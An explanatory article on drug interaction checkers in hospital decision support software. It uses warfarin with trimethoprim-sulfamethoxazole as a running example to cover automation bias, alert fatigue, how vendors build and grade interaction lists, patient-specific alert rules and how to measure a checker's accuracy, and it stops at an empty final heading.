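# Drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support: accuracy, automation bias and uncritical acceptance

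## What an interaction checker does and how it can mislead

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-related advice or warnings as they make decisions. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional design, in which the software matches facts about a patient against a store of medical knowledge and shows the result to the clinician, who then decides. Hospitals use these systems for many purposes, including reminders about overdue tests and lists of possible diagnoses. Warnings about drug orders are among the most widespread uses.

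An interaction checker looks for dangerous drug combinations and contraindications. When a doctor orders a new drug, the checker compares the order with the drugs the patient already takes and, in some systems, with the patient's diseases, allergies and test results. It then displays either an alert or nothing. After an alert, the doctor can change the order or override the alert and continue with the order. Some alerts, called hard stops, block the order, and the doctor cannot simply dismiss them.

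A drug–drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another taken at the same time. Sutton and colleagues cite a figure of up to 65% of hospital inpatients taking combinations that could interact. Far fewer are harmed. Hochheiser, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *A Minimal Information Model for Potential Drug-Drug Interactions*, put the share of inpatients with a clinically important event from an interaction at 5.3% to 14.3%. The figures come from different studies, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable rate of harm, but the gap between them is the reason for having two terms. A potential interaction is any drug pair on an interaction list, whether or not it matters for a particular patient. A clinically relevant interaction is one that a clinician judges could harm that patient.

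A contraindication is a reason not to give a drug to a particular patient, such as another drug, a disease, an allergy or a test result. The word has a stricter meaning on official US drug labels. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US* explains that the Code of Federal Regulations reserves it for situations in which the risk of using the drug clearly outweighs any possible benefit, and the hazard must be known, not theoretical. The contraindications in the FDA label for one common antibiotic, *BACTRIM (sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim) injection, for intravenous use*, include a known allergy, marked liver damage, an age under two months and treatment with the heart-rhythm drug dofetilide. Dofetilide is the only drug in the label's interaction table that is contraindicated. For the others, the advice ranges from avoiding the combination to monitoring a blood test.

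### Two ways in which drugs interact

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the amount of another in the body. It may alter how much of the other drug the gut absorbs, how fast the liver breaks it down or how fast the kidneys remove it. Some cancer drugs, for example, need stomach acid to be absorbed, so patients absorb less of them when they also take acid-reducing drugs. Hochheiser and colleagues cite a 34% fall in exposure to the leukaemia drug nilotinib when patients also took the acid reducer esomeprazole. They also cite a retrospective study that found no difference in how well the leukaemia responded, so a drug's level can change measurably without leaving the patient worse off.

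In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the amount of each drug in the body may stay the same while their effects add up or oppose each other. Warfarin slows blood clotting. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* describes how anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen weaken platelets, the cell fragments that plug a wound, and damage the stomach lining. Hochheiser and colleagues use an estimate that taking these drugs together roughly triples the risk of bleeding from the upper gut compared with taking warfarin alone. Beta-blockers oppose adrenaline by occupying some of the receptors through which it acts.

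Some antidepressants both slow the breakdown of warfarin and impair platelets, according to *Antidepressant-Warfarin Interaction and Associated Gastrointestinal Bleeding Risk in a Case-Control Study*. The difference matters in patient care because the usual blood test for warfarin will reveal the slower breakdown but not the impaired platelets.

### A patient on warfarin who needs an antibiotic

Suppose a hospital patient has taken warfarin for years for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. The patient develops an infection, and a doctor prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic combination sold as Bactrim.

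Warfarin slows clotting by blocking an enzyme that activates vitamin K, which the liver needs to make four of the proteins that clot blood. Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, stress how narrow the margin is between too little effect and too much. Clinicians therefore keep measuring the international normalized ratio (INR), a standardised test of clotting time. A higher INR means slower clotting. It is about 1 in a healthy person not taking warfarin or a similar drug, and the usual target on warfarin is 2 to 3.

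The antibiotic sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin. More warfarin is then left over from previous days when the patient takes each daily tablet, so its level rises even though the dose hasn't changed. The antibiotic also kills gut bacteria that produce vitamin K. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, a decision table by Malone, Horn and colleagues, adds that the antibiotic may also displace warfarin from the blood proteins that carry it.

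Several observational studies link taking warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to bleeding. In one that Vega and colleagues review, older warfarin users in hospital with upper gut bleeding had 3.84 times the odds of a recent prescription for trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Compared with amoxicillin or ampicillin, the odds ratio was 2.80. This comparison is more informative because an infection may itself make bleeding more likely, and patients on either antibiotic presumably had one. Another study found that the odds of bleeding were highest 6 to 10 days after the prescription (odds ratio 2.54) and still raised at 11 to 15 days (2.04), by which time many patients have gone home.

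These are relative figures. Major bleeding affects 4–8% of warfarin users a year, or roughly 0.15–0.3% over a two-week course. Tripling that gives roughly 0.5–0.9%. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the studies defined bleeding differently and hospital patients are sicker than most. Still, most patients who take both drugs will not bleed seriously, but a hospital that treats thousands of them will probably see some who do.

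Stopping either warfarin or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can also be risky. Warfarin's US label, Bryant Ranch Prepack's *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets (crystalline), for oral use* (2023), carries a boxed warning of major or fatal bleeding, but it also lists the drug's uses: to prevent and treat clots in the veins and lungs, and to prevent clots that arise from atrial fibrillation or a replaced heart valve. A patient who stops taking it may have a stroke. The antibiotic is also hard to stop when it treats a severe urinary infection that resists simpler drugs, or pneumocystis pneumonia, a dangerous lung infection. Some patients have an ongoing need for both drugs. *Drug–Drug Interactions Between Oral Anticoagulants and Calcineurin Inhibitors in Nephrotic Syndrome* points out that doctors often add the antibiotic to prevent this pneumonia in patients with nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease that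 promotes clotting.

Prescribers have options between stopping treatment and continuing it unchanged. Malone and colleagues prefer a lower-risk antibiotic where one will work. Otherwise, they recommend cutting the warfarin dose by 10–25% in advance and testing the INR more often, with extra caution in patients over 65. They count levofloxacin among the antibiotics that seem to carry less risk, but Vega and colleagues say it inhibits warfarin's breakdown and report a series of four patients, three of whom had their INR rise to 3.5, 8.12 and 11.5.

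The FDA label also gives inconsistent advice, so a programmer could derive three different alerts from it. Its summary page advises caution with drugs that CYP2C9 breaks down, while its full text advises against the combination. Its entry for warfarin, one of those drugs, advises monitoring.

### Where the advice comes from

The oldest source of interaction alerts is the curated list. Experts read journal articles, drug labels and case reports, then write an entry for each drug pair they think deserves a warning. The software applies each entry as a rule, for example by showing an alert when a patient taking warfarin is prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A reader can, in principle, trace such an alert back to its evidence. But lists differ greatly. Hochheiser and colleagues cite a comparison of three commercial lists in which only 5% of the 8.6 million distinct pairs appeared in all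 three. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, a 2026 comparison of three databases, calls for common rules on severity and for alerts that take account of age, kidney function and genetic differences in CYP2C9.

A second approach is to train a statistical model on the health records of many patients. The model picks out drug combinations that tend to come before harm, and it may find some that no expert has written down. It may also pick up confounding, a misleading association produced by a third factor. If infected patients bleed more often regardless of which antibiotic they receive, a model can wrongly attribute bleeding caused by the infection to the drug. Sutton and colleagues add that users often cannot follow how such a system reaches its recommendations.

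Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, answer questions in ordinary language. A doctor can describe the whole patient and ask what to do about the antibiotic, which isn't possible with a list of interactions. The answer may take sensible account of the INR, the infection and the alternatives, or it may include an invented fact stated just as confidently. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on infectious-disease advice, warns that users easily overlook such inventions because they tend to defer to automated aids. Fluent wording might increase that deference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

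### Four outcomes and the human errors that follow

Whatever the source of its advice, a checker can be right or wrong in two ways each.

| | The order is dangerous for this patient | The order is safe for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker displays an alert** | Correct alert | False alert. Possible human error: the prescriber withholds a drug the patient needs (commission error) |
| **The checker displays nothing** | Missed interaction. Possible human error: the prescriber lets the dangerous order through (omission error) | Correct silence |

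If a patient takes warfarin, an alert about a new antibiotic that interacts with it is correct. If the patient stopped taking warfarin last year but the record still lists it, the same alert appears and is false. If the patient does take warfarin but nobody entered it on admission, the checker displays nothing, just as it would for a harmless order.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the software did not flag it. Doctors also overlook dangerous orders when they have no software, so to attribute an omission to a missing alert, researchers have to compare prescribers who have a checker with prescribers who don't. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the software. It usually follows a false alert, but it can also happen when an alert correctly identifies an interaction and recommends the wrong response. An instruction to stop warfarin at once, regardless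 of the patient's risk of stroke, could be an example.

### Automation bias, alert fatigue and reasonable trust

Both errors can come from automation bias, which means using a machine's advice as a substitute for looking for and weighing the information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition in which the advice serves as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments across several fields, found the bias in experts as well as beginners.

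Automation bias is defined by how a person reaches a decision, so it can be present even when the decision turns out well. A doctor who cancels an order because of a correct alert, without looking at the patient's record, shows the bias but does no harm in that case. Verification is the opposite habit of checking the advice against an independent source, such as a drug reference or the patient's record. Even so, Lyell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which people viewed all the information they needed to reject wrong advice and still followed it.

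Alert fatigue is a different failure, in which clinicians respond appropriately to fewer alerts because they receive too many. Sutton and colleagues describe clinicians who see so many insignificant warnings that they start dismissing warnings regardless of importance. Alert fatigue leads doctors to give the software too little weight, whereas automation bias leads them to give it too much. The same doctor could make both errors in one shift, each time by failing to check whether the software was right.

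An override does not by itself prove alert fatigue. Overriding a false alert is the right response. Even when an alert is correct, a doctor may continue the antibiotic, lower the warfarin dose and order an INR test for two days later. The hospital's log will show an override, even though the doctor read the warning and acted on it.

It is also reasonable to rely on a tool that is usually right. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, note that most research finds clinicians perform better overall with decision support, although the tools introduce new errors. If a checker's alerts are correct 95 times in 100, a prescriber who follows them all will be wrong five times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those errors do and how long checking would take. Following an alert at once makes sense when the alternative drug is just as good for the patient, but if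 the alert would rule out the only suitable antibiotic, it is worth spending a few minutes checking the patient's record first. A prescriber with reasonable trust adjusts it to the stakes and the tool's track record, and stops trusting an alert that the patient's record contradicts, whereas a prescriber with automation bias keeps trusting it.

In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because a system's reliability encourages both. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* states that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, particularly if they are handling several tasks at the end of a shift.

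### Why do clinicians both dismiss alerts and follow wrong ones?

Clinicians override most interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites rates from 49% to 96%. But people can also trust alerts too much. When Lyell and colleagues showed medical students false alerts in simple simulated cases, 69.2% left out a safe medicine, compared with 3.3% when the students had no checker.

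Different settings may explain some of the conflict. The students saw few alerts and had heard that they were highly accurate, whereas a ward doctor may dismiss dozens of irrelevant alerts in a week. Many overrides may also be correct decisions about false alerts, in which case a high override rate reflects a poor checker more than careless doctors.

The two figures also measure different things. An override rate measures how often clinicians dismiss the alerts they see, so it does not include interactions that the checker missed. A doctor who dismisses nine in ten alerts could still assume that an order is safe when no alert appears.

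## How a prescription becomes an alert

When a doctor orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin, an alert can appear within moments, but most of the decisions behind it were made long before. An editor at a vendor that sells drug databases to hospitals read the evidence, listed the pair and graded its severity. The hospital later chose which grades its doctors would see. An error at any of these stages is hard to spot on the ward, where the doctor sees only an alert or an ordinary order screen.

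### From evidence to a listed pair

Editors draw on laboratory studies, trials in people, case reports and drug labels. A laboratory study can show that sulfamethoxazole slows the enzyme that breaks down warfarin, but not whether a patient on an ordinary dose will bleed. Trials in people give better evidence of this, although some measure only drug levels in a few healthy volunteers. *Information needs for making clinical recommendations about potential drug-drug interactions* cautions that results may not carry over from healthy people to patients, or from unusually large doses to normal ones. Case reports document harm in single patients but don't show how many others took both drugs safely.

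Drug labels contain much of this evidence, but they are also a common source of weak entries. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) consulted a panel that included five database vendors for *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*. The vendors said a shortage of published research forced them to rely on labels, which they called inaccurate, outdated and inconsistent between countries.

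Merative's December 2023 *Micromedex solutions drug interactions policy* shows how one vendor turns such judgements into rules. A pair qualifies if the combination is contraindicated, if a human study had at least six subjects, or if a case report scores 5 or more ("probable") on a scale of how likely it is that the interaction caused the harm. Test-tube or animal data alone are not enough. Drugs whose effects add up also qualify when the combined effect often harms patients, as with anticoagulants (clot-preventing drugs such as warfarin).

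The interaction between warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would easily meet the six-subject minimum, but that minimum is low. A study of that size may show that a drug's level rises, but it can't show how often bleeding follows.

Malone, Gephart and colleagues (2023) report in *Meaningful Drug Interaction Alerts* that the evidence for most interactions consists of case reports and theory about how the drugs behave. They tested one theoretical concern, that the steroid dexamethasone might weaken the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, by comparing 172 patients who had a clot with 344 who did not. The odds ratio was 1.15 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 4.18). This result neither supports a warning nor rules out the danger, and the editor still has to decide whether to list the interaction.

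### Severity grades

The publisher Elsevier rates the severity of drug interactions on four levels, described in *What are Drug Interaction Severity Ratings?* (2020). Level 1 is for contraindicated combinations. At level 2 (major), clinicians should act before or when the patient starts taking both drugs, for example by changing a dose. At level 3 (moderate), monitoring is usually enough, and at level 4 (minor), most patients will notice nothing.

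The warfarin pair could reasonably go in level 2 or level 3. The decision table by Malone, Horn and colleagues recommends reducing the warfarin dose in advance if no other antibiotic is suitable, which fits level 2. The FDA label's entry for warfarin advises monitoring, which is closer to level 3. If a hospital shows its doctors only the top two levels, the alert will appear only if the editor follows the decision table.

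A severe grade can also rest on weak evidence. *Countrywide prevalence of critical drug interactions in Hungarian outpatients* explains that the Lexicomp database rates severity and the reliability of the evidence separately, and has a third rating for what to do, from A (no known interaction) to X (avoid the combination). If the screen shows only the severity, doctors can't tell a danger established in trials from one suspected after a few case reports.

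### Why vendors tend to list too much

Interaction lists are long. *Similarity and Consistency Assessment of Three Major Online Drug-Drug Interaction Resources* counted 65,446 drug pairs in Micromedex, 51,481 in the British National Formulary and 38,037 in a third list, Thesaurus.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason vendors' lists include so many interactions. In *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), Ridgely and Greenberg described how vendors' lawyers warned their clients that leaving an interaction off the list could lead to a claim. They also found practically no case law on the subject, so courts had barely defined the risk. The incentive is still easy to understand, because a missed interaction can leave one patient badly injured and expose an obvious gap in the vendor's list, whereas false alerts take a few seconds from each of thousands of doctors, and nobody is likely to sue over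 that.

Drug labels make the databases' interaction lists longer. Elsevier includes every interaction that an FDA label calls contraindicated, regardless of other clinical data. Merative cites expert advice that databases need not follow a label that conflicts with the evidence, but the first criterion it gives for listing a pair of drugs is that the combination is contraindicated.

Vendors also sell to customers with very different patients. A drug pair that hardly matters in a children's hospital may matter a great deal in a nursing home, and the vendors on Phansalkar's panel said they could not tailor their lists to each population. Some vendors now have a commercial reason to shorten their lists. Merative, for example, advertises its stricter criteria as a remedy for alert fatigue. But a vendor that removes an entry still bears the legal risk, while its customers get most of the benefit.

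### Codes, classes and the patient's drug list

Before a rule can run, someone has to translate its drug names into codes. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, used three standard vocabularies: RxNorm for drugs, LOINC for laboratory tests and SNOMED CT for diagnoses. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole has several brand names and comes as tablets, a liquid and an infusion, and the rule needs the code for each product. If a product's code is missing from the rule, or if a local drug file gives the product the code for plain trimethoprim, the checker does not show an alert for it.

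Editors can save work by listing a whole class of drugs, and they often have little choice, because nobody has run trials on every member. But a class listing can turn one drug's interaction into a warning about every drug in the class. Two calcium channel blockers, diltiazem and verapamil, inhibit the liver enzyme CYP3A4, but Phansalkar and colleagues note that the others are unlikely to do so. A class-wide alert about that enzyme would be wrong for most of the class. References also disagree about which drugs belong to a class. When Malone and colleagues compared several references, classes averaged 23 drugs, and the references had an average of only 3.8 in common.

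*Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) CDS IG*, published by the health data standards organisation HL7, describes how an order is checked. The hospital's record system sends the checking service the new order, the patient's current drugs and, where possible, other data. The service applies its rules and returns a "card", a short message that may include suggested alternatives.

Most existing systems check for interactions when the doctor signs the order. HL7 also allows a check when the doctor first selects the drug, in the hope that a warning will be more useful while the doctor is still deciding. The earlier check has less information, because the doctor may not yet have entered a dose or the length of the course.

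An outdated medication list makes the match less reliable at either point. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* lists alerts that conflict with the patient's actual medicines as a known flaw of these systems. Some gaps are deliberate, as in HL7's example of a patient who has agreed to share an antidepressant prescription only with the mental health clinician who wrote it. The antidepressant interacts with a painkiller the patient takes, but no alert appears if the checker can't access the hidden prescription. HL7 recommends against giving the checker special access unless the hospital has an emergency procedure for opening restricted records.

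Pair rules look for two drugs taken together, so they also miss harm that begins when a patient stops a drug, as Phansalkar and colleagues point out. In the warfarin example, if the doctor lowers the warfarin dose for the antibiotic course, the reduced dose may be too low once the course ends, and the rule gives no reminder to raise it.

### One rule, with and without the patient's details

Most commercial checkers, according to Chou and colleagues, look up the ingredients and ignore dose, route, timing and the patient's condition. In plain pseudocode, such a rule for the warfarin pair looks like this:

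```
WHEN a prescriber signs an order for either drug
IF the active drug list contains warfarin
   AND trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole
THEN interrupt: "Major interaction: risk of bleeding"
```

The alert is identical for a frail patient with a high INR and for one whose doctor has already adjusted the dose.

HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* gives a more detailed rule for warfarin taken with anti-inflammatory painkillers. If the painkiller is diclofenac gel, the rule requires no special precautions, because in one study the body absorbed only about 6% as much diclofenac from the gel as from systemic treatment. For other painkillers, the doctor should assess the risk if the patient takes a stomach-protecting drug. If the patient doesn't take one and has had a stomach bleed, is over 65 or takes certain other drugs, the rule advises using the combination only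 if the benefit outweighs the risk. The rule ranks patients by risk but doesn't estimate how many will bleed, because HL7 lists the frequency of harm as unknown.

The same approach can be applied to the antibiotic. The cut-offs in this version are illustrative and are not clinical advice:

```
WHEN a prescriber signs an order for either drug

  antibiotic_active = current order for trimethoprim-
                      sulfamethoxazole, oral or infused   (route)
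  warfarin_active   = current order for warfarin,
                      or last dose under 5 days ago       (timing)

  IF either one is not active
     show nothing

ELSE IF latest INR is above 3, over 3 days old or missing
       OR creatinine clearance is under 30 mL/min or missing
     interrupt: "Check INR and kidney function.
                 Use another antibiotic if one will work."

ELSE IF warfarin dose is already 10-25% lower           (dose)
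       AND the record has an INR order for the next 3 days
     show a passive note: "Interaction: INR test due."

  ELSE
     interrupt: "Change the antibiotic, or lower the
                 warfarin dose and order an INR test."
```

Creatinine clearance estimates how well the kidneys filter the blood, which matters here because the kidneys help remove the antibiotic. Suppose the patient has healthy kidneys and had an INR of 2.4 yesterday. The first order reaches the rule's last branch and interrupts the doctor. If the doctor lowers the warfarin dose and orders an INR test before signing again, the rule shows only a note.

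This rule shows an interruptive alert when it finds no recent INR, which will produce some false alerts. Treating a missing result as normal would instead lead to missed interactions, which are harder to notice than false alerts.

The extra conditions also don't correct an inaccurate medication list. If the record still shows warfarin that the patient stopped last year, the longer rule raises the same false alert as the short one unless the software can check when the patient last took a dose. It often can on a ward, because nurses record each dose they give. The computable version of the painkiller rule, HL7's *Warfarin NSAIDs Order Sign Recommendation* (2026), uses those administration records as well as prescriptions. There is usually no comparable record for tablets taken at home.

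Chou and colleagues tested how many alerts such rules could filter out. They wrote patient-specific rules for eight drug combinations and ran them on three months of records from an Arizona hospital. Simple pair rules would have produced 3,020 alerts, and the new rules classed 1,584 of them (52.4%) as needing no special precautions. The share varied greatly by combination. For warfarin with antidepressants, the new rule removed only 4 of 468 alerts and put 368 in its most serious category.

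The rule removed all 849 alerts for the antidepressant citalopram combined with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. This result calls for caution because the rule uses heart tracings (ECGs) among other risk factors, and these may have been missing from the test data, which covered diagnoses, drug orders and laboratory results. The study also did not measure whether patients whose alerts were removed came to harm.

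A rule with precise conditions can seem better supported by evidence than it is. Malone and colleagues found that researchers rarely study the dose limits and laboratory values at which an interaction becomes dangerous. An expert panel usually has to choose the cut-off, and another panel might choose differently. Rules learned from patient data might supply better cut-offs, but only if the patterns in those data are real.

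### Alerts about diseases, allergies, duplicates and test results

The same software usually runs other checks on the antibiotic order. Each depends on a different part of the record.

| Alert | What the record must contain | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Drug–disease | A current, coded diagnosis | Silence because nobody entered the diagnosis |
| Allergy | The substance and the reaction it caused | A false alert about a harmless ingredient or a mild past reaction |
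| Duplicate therapy | All active drugs, their classes and their dates | A false alert about an intentional overlap |
| Laboratory-based | A recent result with its date and unit | A decision based on an old or missing result |

A drug–disease alert could warn that the antibiotic is contraindicated in a patient with marked liver damage. If the diagnosis appears only in a typed note, the checker will probably miss it. Phansalkar's panel noted that clinicians disagree about what counts as "renal failure", so a programmer has no agreed value to put in the rule. In *The Development of Practice Recommendations for Drug-Disease Interactions*, reviewers decide separately whether an interaction is clinically relevant and whether it needs an alert. The distinction is useful because routine care may already address a real risk.

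Allergy checks compare the ingredients of a new drug with the substances on the patient's allergy list. Wolters Kluwer's *Pharmacy leaders can impact patient care through precision drug alerting* (2025) describes hospitals that recorded allergies against specific products to improve accuracy. As a result, the checker also raised alerts about inactive ingredients, such as corn starch, in unrelated medicines. Wolters Kluwer, which sells the Medi-Span database, recommends recording the active ingredient and how severe the reaction was.

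Wolters Kluwer identifies duplicate therapy by checking whether two drugs belong to the same class. Doctors often give heparin alongside warfarin until the warfarin takes effect, so a checker that groups both as anticoagulants will flag a standard treatment.

Alerts that use laboratory results can be much more selective. Trimethoprim, for example, may raise potassium, which can disturb the heartbeat. Chou and colleagues cite a hospital that limited interrupting alerts about potassium-raising combinations to patients with a recent level of at least 5 mmol/L. Interruptions fell by 92.8%, with no statistically significant change in how often patients developed high potassium. Showing the result in the alert without using it to filter alerts seems to achieve less. In a randomised trial they also cite, doctors who saw the latest values in the alert text followed the advice no more often than doctors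 who did not.

### Which alerts to show, and to whom

A hospital that buys a list still has to decide which severity levels to display. Showing only contraindicated pairs keeps alerts rare, but it would probably remove the warfarin alert, since few editors would grade that pair as contraindicated. Including major interactions restores that alert and adds many others. Including moderate ones lowers the chance that a real danger goes without an alert, but causes far more interruptions. Hospitals are not always free to make this choice. Ridgely and Greenberg describe contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the vendor's severity levels.

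Hospitals can also send different alerts to different staff. Wolters Kluwer suggests that pharmacists could see every interaction while prescribers see only those that require an action. Phansalkar's panel opposed separate lists for the two professions because a pharmacist might then phone about a warning the doctor had never seen. It was more open to alerts for nurses alone when the only remedy is to give two drugs at different times of day. That distinction seems sensible, because the warfarin alert may lead to a new antibiotic, a new dose or an extra blood test, so the doctor and the pharmacist both need it. Alerts can also vary by location. For example, Wolters Kluwer says a hospital could switch off alcohol warnings on its wards and keep them in its outpatient clinics.

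The remaining choice is how forcefully to present each alert. A passive note appears beside the order without interrupting the doctor. It suits low-risk interactions and cases where the doctor has already acted, but doctors may overlook it. Chou and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why patient-specific potassium alerts, none of which interrupted the doctor, had a negligible effect in a trial.

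An interruptive alert covers the screen until the doctor responds, so it is hard to miss. It makes sense when a delay could cause harm and the doctor has a realistic alternative. But each interruption takes time and adds to alert fatigue, so if a hospital interrupts for everything, doctors may start to miss these alerts too.

Hard stops offer the strongest protection against a dangerous order. *Impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on prescribing patterns in a teaching hospital*, by Pinto, Feio and colleagues, describes a hospital that reserved hard stops for the interactions with the highest clinical risk. Alerts for the ten drug pairs that doctors had most often prescribed together fell by 67% to 100%. Doctors evidently changed their prescribing, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to the hard stops without a comparison hospital. It is also unclear from the fall in alerts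 whether patients received suitable alternatives.

That last point weighs against a hard stop for the warfarin pair. A patient with pneumocystis pneumonia may need this antibiotic urgently. Researchers ended a randomised trial of a near-hard stop for this pair early because the stop delayed treatment for four patients. A hard stop is easier to justify when hardly any patient needs the combination and someone can lift the block quickly.

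### What the system records

The software then stores the doctor's response. HL7 distinguishes four outcomes for a card that suggests an action: the doctor accepts the suggestion, ignores the card, dismisses it with a reason or dismisses it without one.

The hospital's override rate depends partly on which buttons the card includes. When a doctor keeps the antibiotic and orders an INR test, the log shows the card as dismissed if it suggested only a different antibiotic, but as accepted if it also offered the test as a button.

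Repeated alerts distort the count further. A doctor may see the same card twice, first when selecting the antibiotic and again when signing the prescription. HL7 lets the hospital suppress the second card but doesn't make this the default, because in a teaching hospital a junior doctor may select the drug and a senior doctor may sign for it, in which case the senior doctor would be seeing the warning for the first time.

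## How to measure the accuracy of an interaction checker

To measure accuracy, a hospital has to compare the checker's output with an independent judgement of which orders were dangerous. An override log can't replace that judgement, because it records how doctors responded to alerts, and doctors can override correct alerts and accept false ones. The procedure is the same whether the alerts come from a curated list, a statistical model or a language model.

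### Choosing what to count

Testers first choose whether to evaluate drug pairs, orders or patients. A test on drug pairs measures the quality of the checker's list of interactions, for example whether it includes warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and gives sound advice. A test on orders is closer to what doctors experience, because it also includes the patient's doses, test results and medication list, along with any mistakes in them. A test on patients measures how many at-risk patients received at least one correct alert.

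A checker's measured accuracy can change greatly depending on whether results are counted by patient or by order. Suppose a patient has one dangerous order and nine safe ones, and the checker displays an alert for all ten. Counting by patient gives one success, even though nine of the ten alerts are false when counted by order.

Counting by order also gives common combinations more weight. In the Arizona test by Chou and colleagues, one of the eight combinations produced more than a quarter of the simple alerts, so a mistake in the rule for that combination would affect a count of orders far more than a count of combinations.

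### Building a reference standard

Testers measure a checker's accuracy by comparing its output with a reference standard, a set of answers they treat as correct. The easiest standard to use is another interaction list, but agreement between two lists is weak evidence that either is right. The editors of both lists may have relied on the same drug label, and testers would then count an error in that label as a correct answer. Even accurate lists describe only how drugs interact in general, so they cannot show whether a particular patient is in danger.

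Actual harm is hard to use as a standard because it is rare (about one in 200 potential interactions led to harm in three Australian hospitals) and because good care can prevent it. If an alert leads a doctor to lower the warfarin dose and the patient doesn't bleed, a test based on harm would count that alert as false.

Expert judgement about individual patients is usually the best standard available. A hospital could obtain it as follows:

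1. Draw a random sample of orders, including orders for which the checker displayed nothing.
2. Define a dangerous order in advance, for example as one that needs a different drug, a different dose or extra monitoring.
3. Ask at least two pharmacists or doctors to judge each order separately from the full patient record, without seeing the checker's output.
4. Measure how often they agree, and have them settle their disagreements.
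5. Compare their answers with the checker's output and count the correct alerts, false alerts, missed interactions and correct silences.

The experts should not see the checker's output, because a warning could sway them as it sways prescribers. They also need to judge orders that triggered no alert, because reviewing only the alerts can't reveal interactions the checker missed.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when most orders are safe. Suppose two pharmacists each call 10 of 100 orders dangerous, but they agree on only five of those. They still agree on 90 orders in total, because both call 85 of them safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

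```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement)
        / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Here chance agreement is 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the experts' kappa is low, the definition of a dangerous order probably needs revising before anyone uses it to evaluate software.

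Expert review can produce very different results from an interaction list. *Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance* covers 314 inpatients at two Swiss hospitals. Two checkers produced an average of 15.5 alerts per patient, while clinical pharmacologists recommended an average of 0.8 treatment changes. If each change had resulted from a separate alert, about 5% of alerts would have led to a change.

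That 5% is only a rough guide to accuracy. The experts looked for problems beyond drug pairs, such as interactions with food. A correct alert may also call for a blood test without any change in treatment. The experts classified the checkers' own alerts too, so they knew what the software had flagged. In about 70% of their decisions, an alert's relevance depended on details that a comparison of two lists would have missed, such as other illnesses and laboratory results.

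### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Three measures summarise the counts:

```
sensitivity = correct alerts
              / (correct alerts + missed interactions)

specificity = correct silences
              / (correct silences + false alerts)

positive predictive value = correct alerts
                            / (correct alerts + false alerts)
```

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that the checker flags, and specificity is the share of safe orders that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the chance that an alert on the screen is correct, so it is the measure closest to a doctor's experience.

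Suppose a checker with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 drug pairs, of which 100 need action. It flags 90 of those 100 pairs and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900 pairs, which adds 990 false alerts. Of its 1,080 alerts, 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value is 8.3%.

A vendor could truthfully call a checker 90% accurate if it classified 9,000 of 10,000 drug pairs correctly. But if only 100 of those pairs were dangerous, software that never displayed an alert would be right about the other 9,900 and so be 99% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure when dangerous pairs are rare.

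The low positive predictive value comes mostly from the base rate, which is the share of pairs that need action. This table keeps the same checker and changes only the base rate:

| Pairs needing action, out of 10,000 | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed interactions | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 999 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 100 (1%) | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 450 | 950 | 50 | 32.1% |
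| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50.0% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90.0% |

A checker may therefore seem much better in intensive care, where patients are sicker and take more drugs, than in a clinic for healthy young adults. The last row shows how a vendor's test can mislead a buyer. If the test uses equal numbers of dangerous and safe pairs, 90% of the alerts will be correct, but the percentage will be much lower on a ward where only 1% of pairs need action. For half of its alerts to be correct on that ward, with the same sensitivity, the checker would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

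Missed interactions are the hardest of the four outcomes to count. In the original example, the checker displays nothing for 8,920 pairs, and 10 of those are dangerous. If experts review a random 500 of them and find one dangerous pair, the estimated total is about 18 missed interactions, but the 95% confidence interval runs from fewer than one to about 100. A hospital can narrow the range by reviewing more of the pairs that other lists flag, as long as it corrects for oversampling them.

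### How far commercial databases disagree

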